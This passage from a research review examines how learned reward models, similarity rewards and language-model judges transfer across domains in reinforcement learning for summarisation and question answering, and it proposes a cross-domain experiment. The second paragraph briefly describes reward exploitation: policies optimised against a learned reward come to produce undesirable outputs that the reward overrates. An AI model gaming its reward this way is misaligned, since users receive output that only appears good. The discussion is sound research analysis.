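### Learned rewards under shift

A learned reward model can score text from any domain without a reference or a label set. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model, trained only on comparisons of Reddit summaries, agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries. Two labellers agreed 66.9% of the time, so the model had little room to do better. However, Reddit posts and news articles are both everyday English prose, and agreement on existing summaries does not guarantee that a policy can safely optimise the score.

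Learned rewards can fail in a new domain for reasons that nobody can find by inspecting a formula. Pang and colleagues (2023) describe how a learned reward can score undesirable outputs highly when the texts it scores differ from those it was trained on. Reinforcement learning then makes those outputs more common. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was biased towards longer summaries even on texts like those it was trained on. When a human editor had improved a summary by shortening it, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. This bias may do little harm where summaries tend to be too short, but more in a domain where brevity matters.

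An intermediate option is to reuse a model that compares two texts. O'Neill and Bollegala (2019) used models trained to score sentence similarity as rewards for image captioning. This can reward a paraphrase that BLEU would miss. It still requires references, and a model trained on everyday sentences may rate "the appeal was allowed" and "the appeal was dismissed" as very similar.

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, used a language model to decide whether an answer agrees with a reference. They worked with questions from medicine, chemistry, psychology, economics and education, where answers are often free text and simple matching fails. Different language models gave consistent yes-or-no judgements as long as an expert had written a reference answer. The researchers also trained a single 7-billion-parameter reward model to judge answers in all these fields, without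 extensive labelling in each. Policies trained with their method clearly outperformed larger open models, including Qwen2.5-72B, on free-form answers.

A language model judge of this kind can treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer, which removes the worst problem with word-overlap rewards in mathematics and science, but it still needs expert references. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than accuracy, because language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. A yes-or-no verdict suits a question with one correct answer better than a summary, which can contain both correct and incorrect claims.

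### Varying the reward and the domain together

An experiment has to vary both the reward and the domain to show which kind of reward transfers best. Of the experiments described here, Pasunuru and Bansal's comes closest, with three kinds of training and two test collections, but both collections are news and the second was scored only by overlap. Zhang and colleagues compared their rewards at two hospitals and found the same ranking at both. However, they trained separate models for each hospital, so they showed that the comparison is repeatable but didn't test whether a policy trained at one hospital would do well at the other. Stiennon and colleagues moved a policy between more distant domains, but on news they compared it with supervised models, not with a policy trained on ROUGE.

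A better test would train three policies from the same starting model on news, one with an overlap reward, one with an entailment reward and one with a learned reward, then run them unchanged on other domains, such as court judgments and clinical reviews. Experts would count unsupported statements in summaries of equal length. With independent samples, a manageable 290 or so summaries per policy would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share with unsupported statements. Detecting a fall from 30% to 25% would take about 1,250 per policy, which is a lot of expert reading for legal or medical texts.
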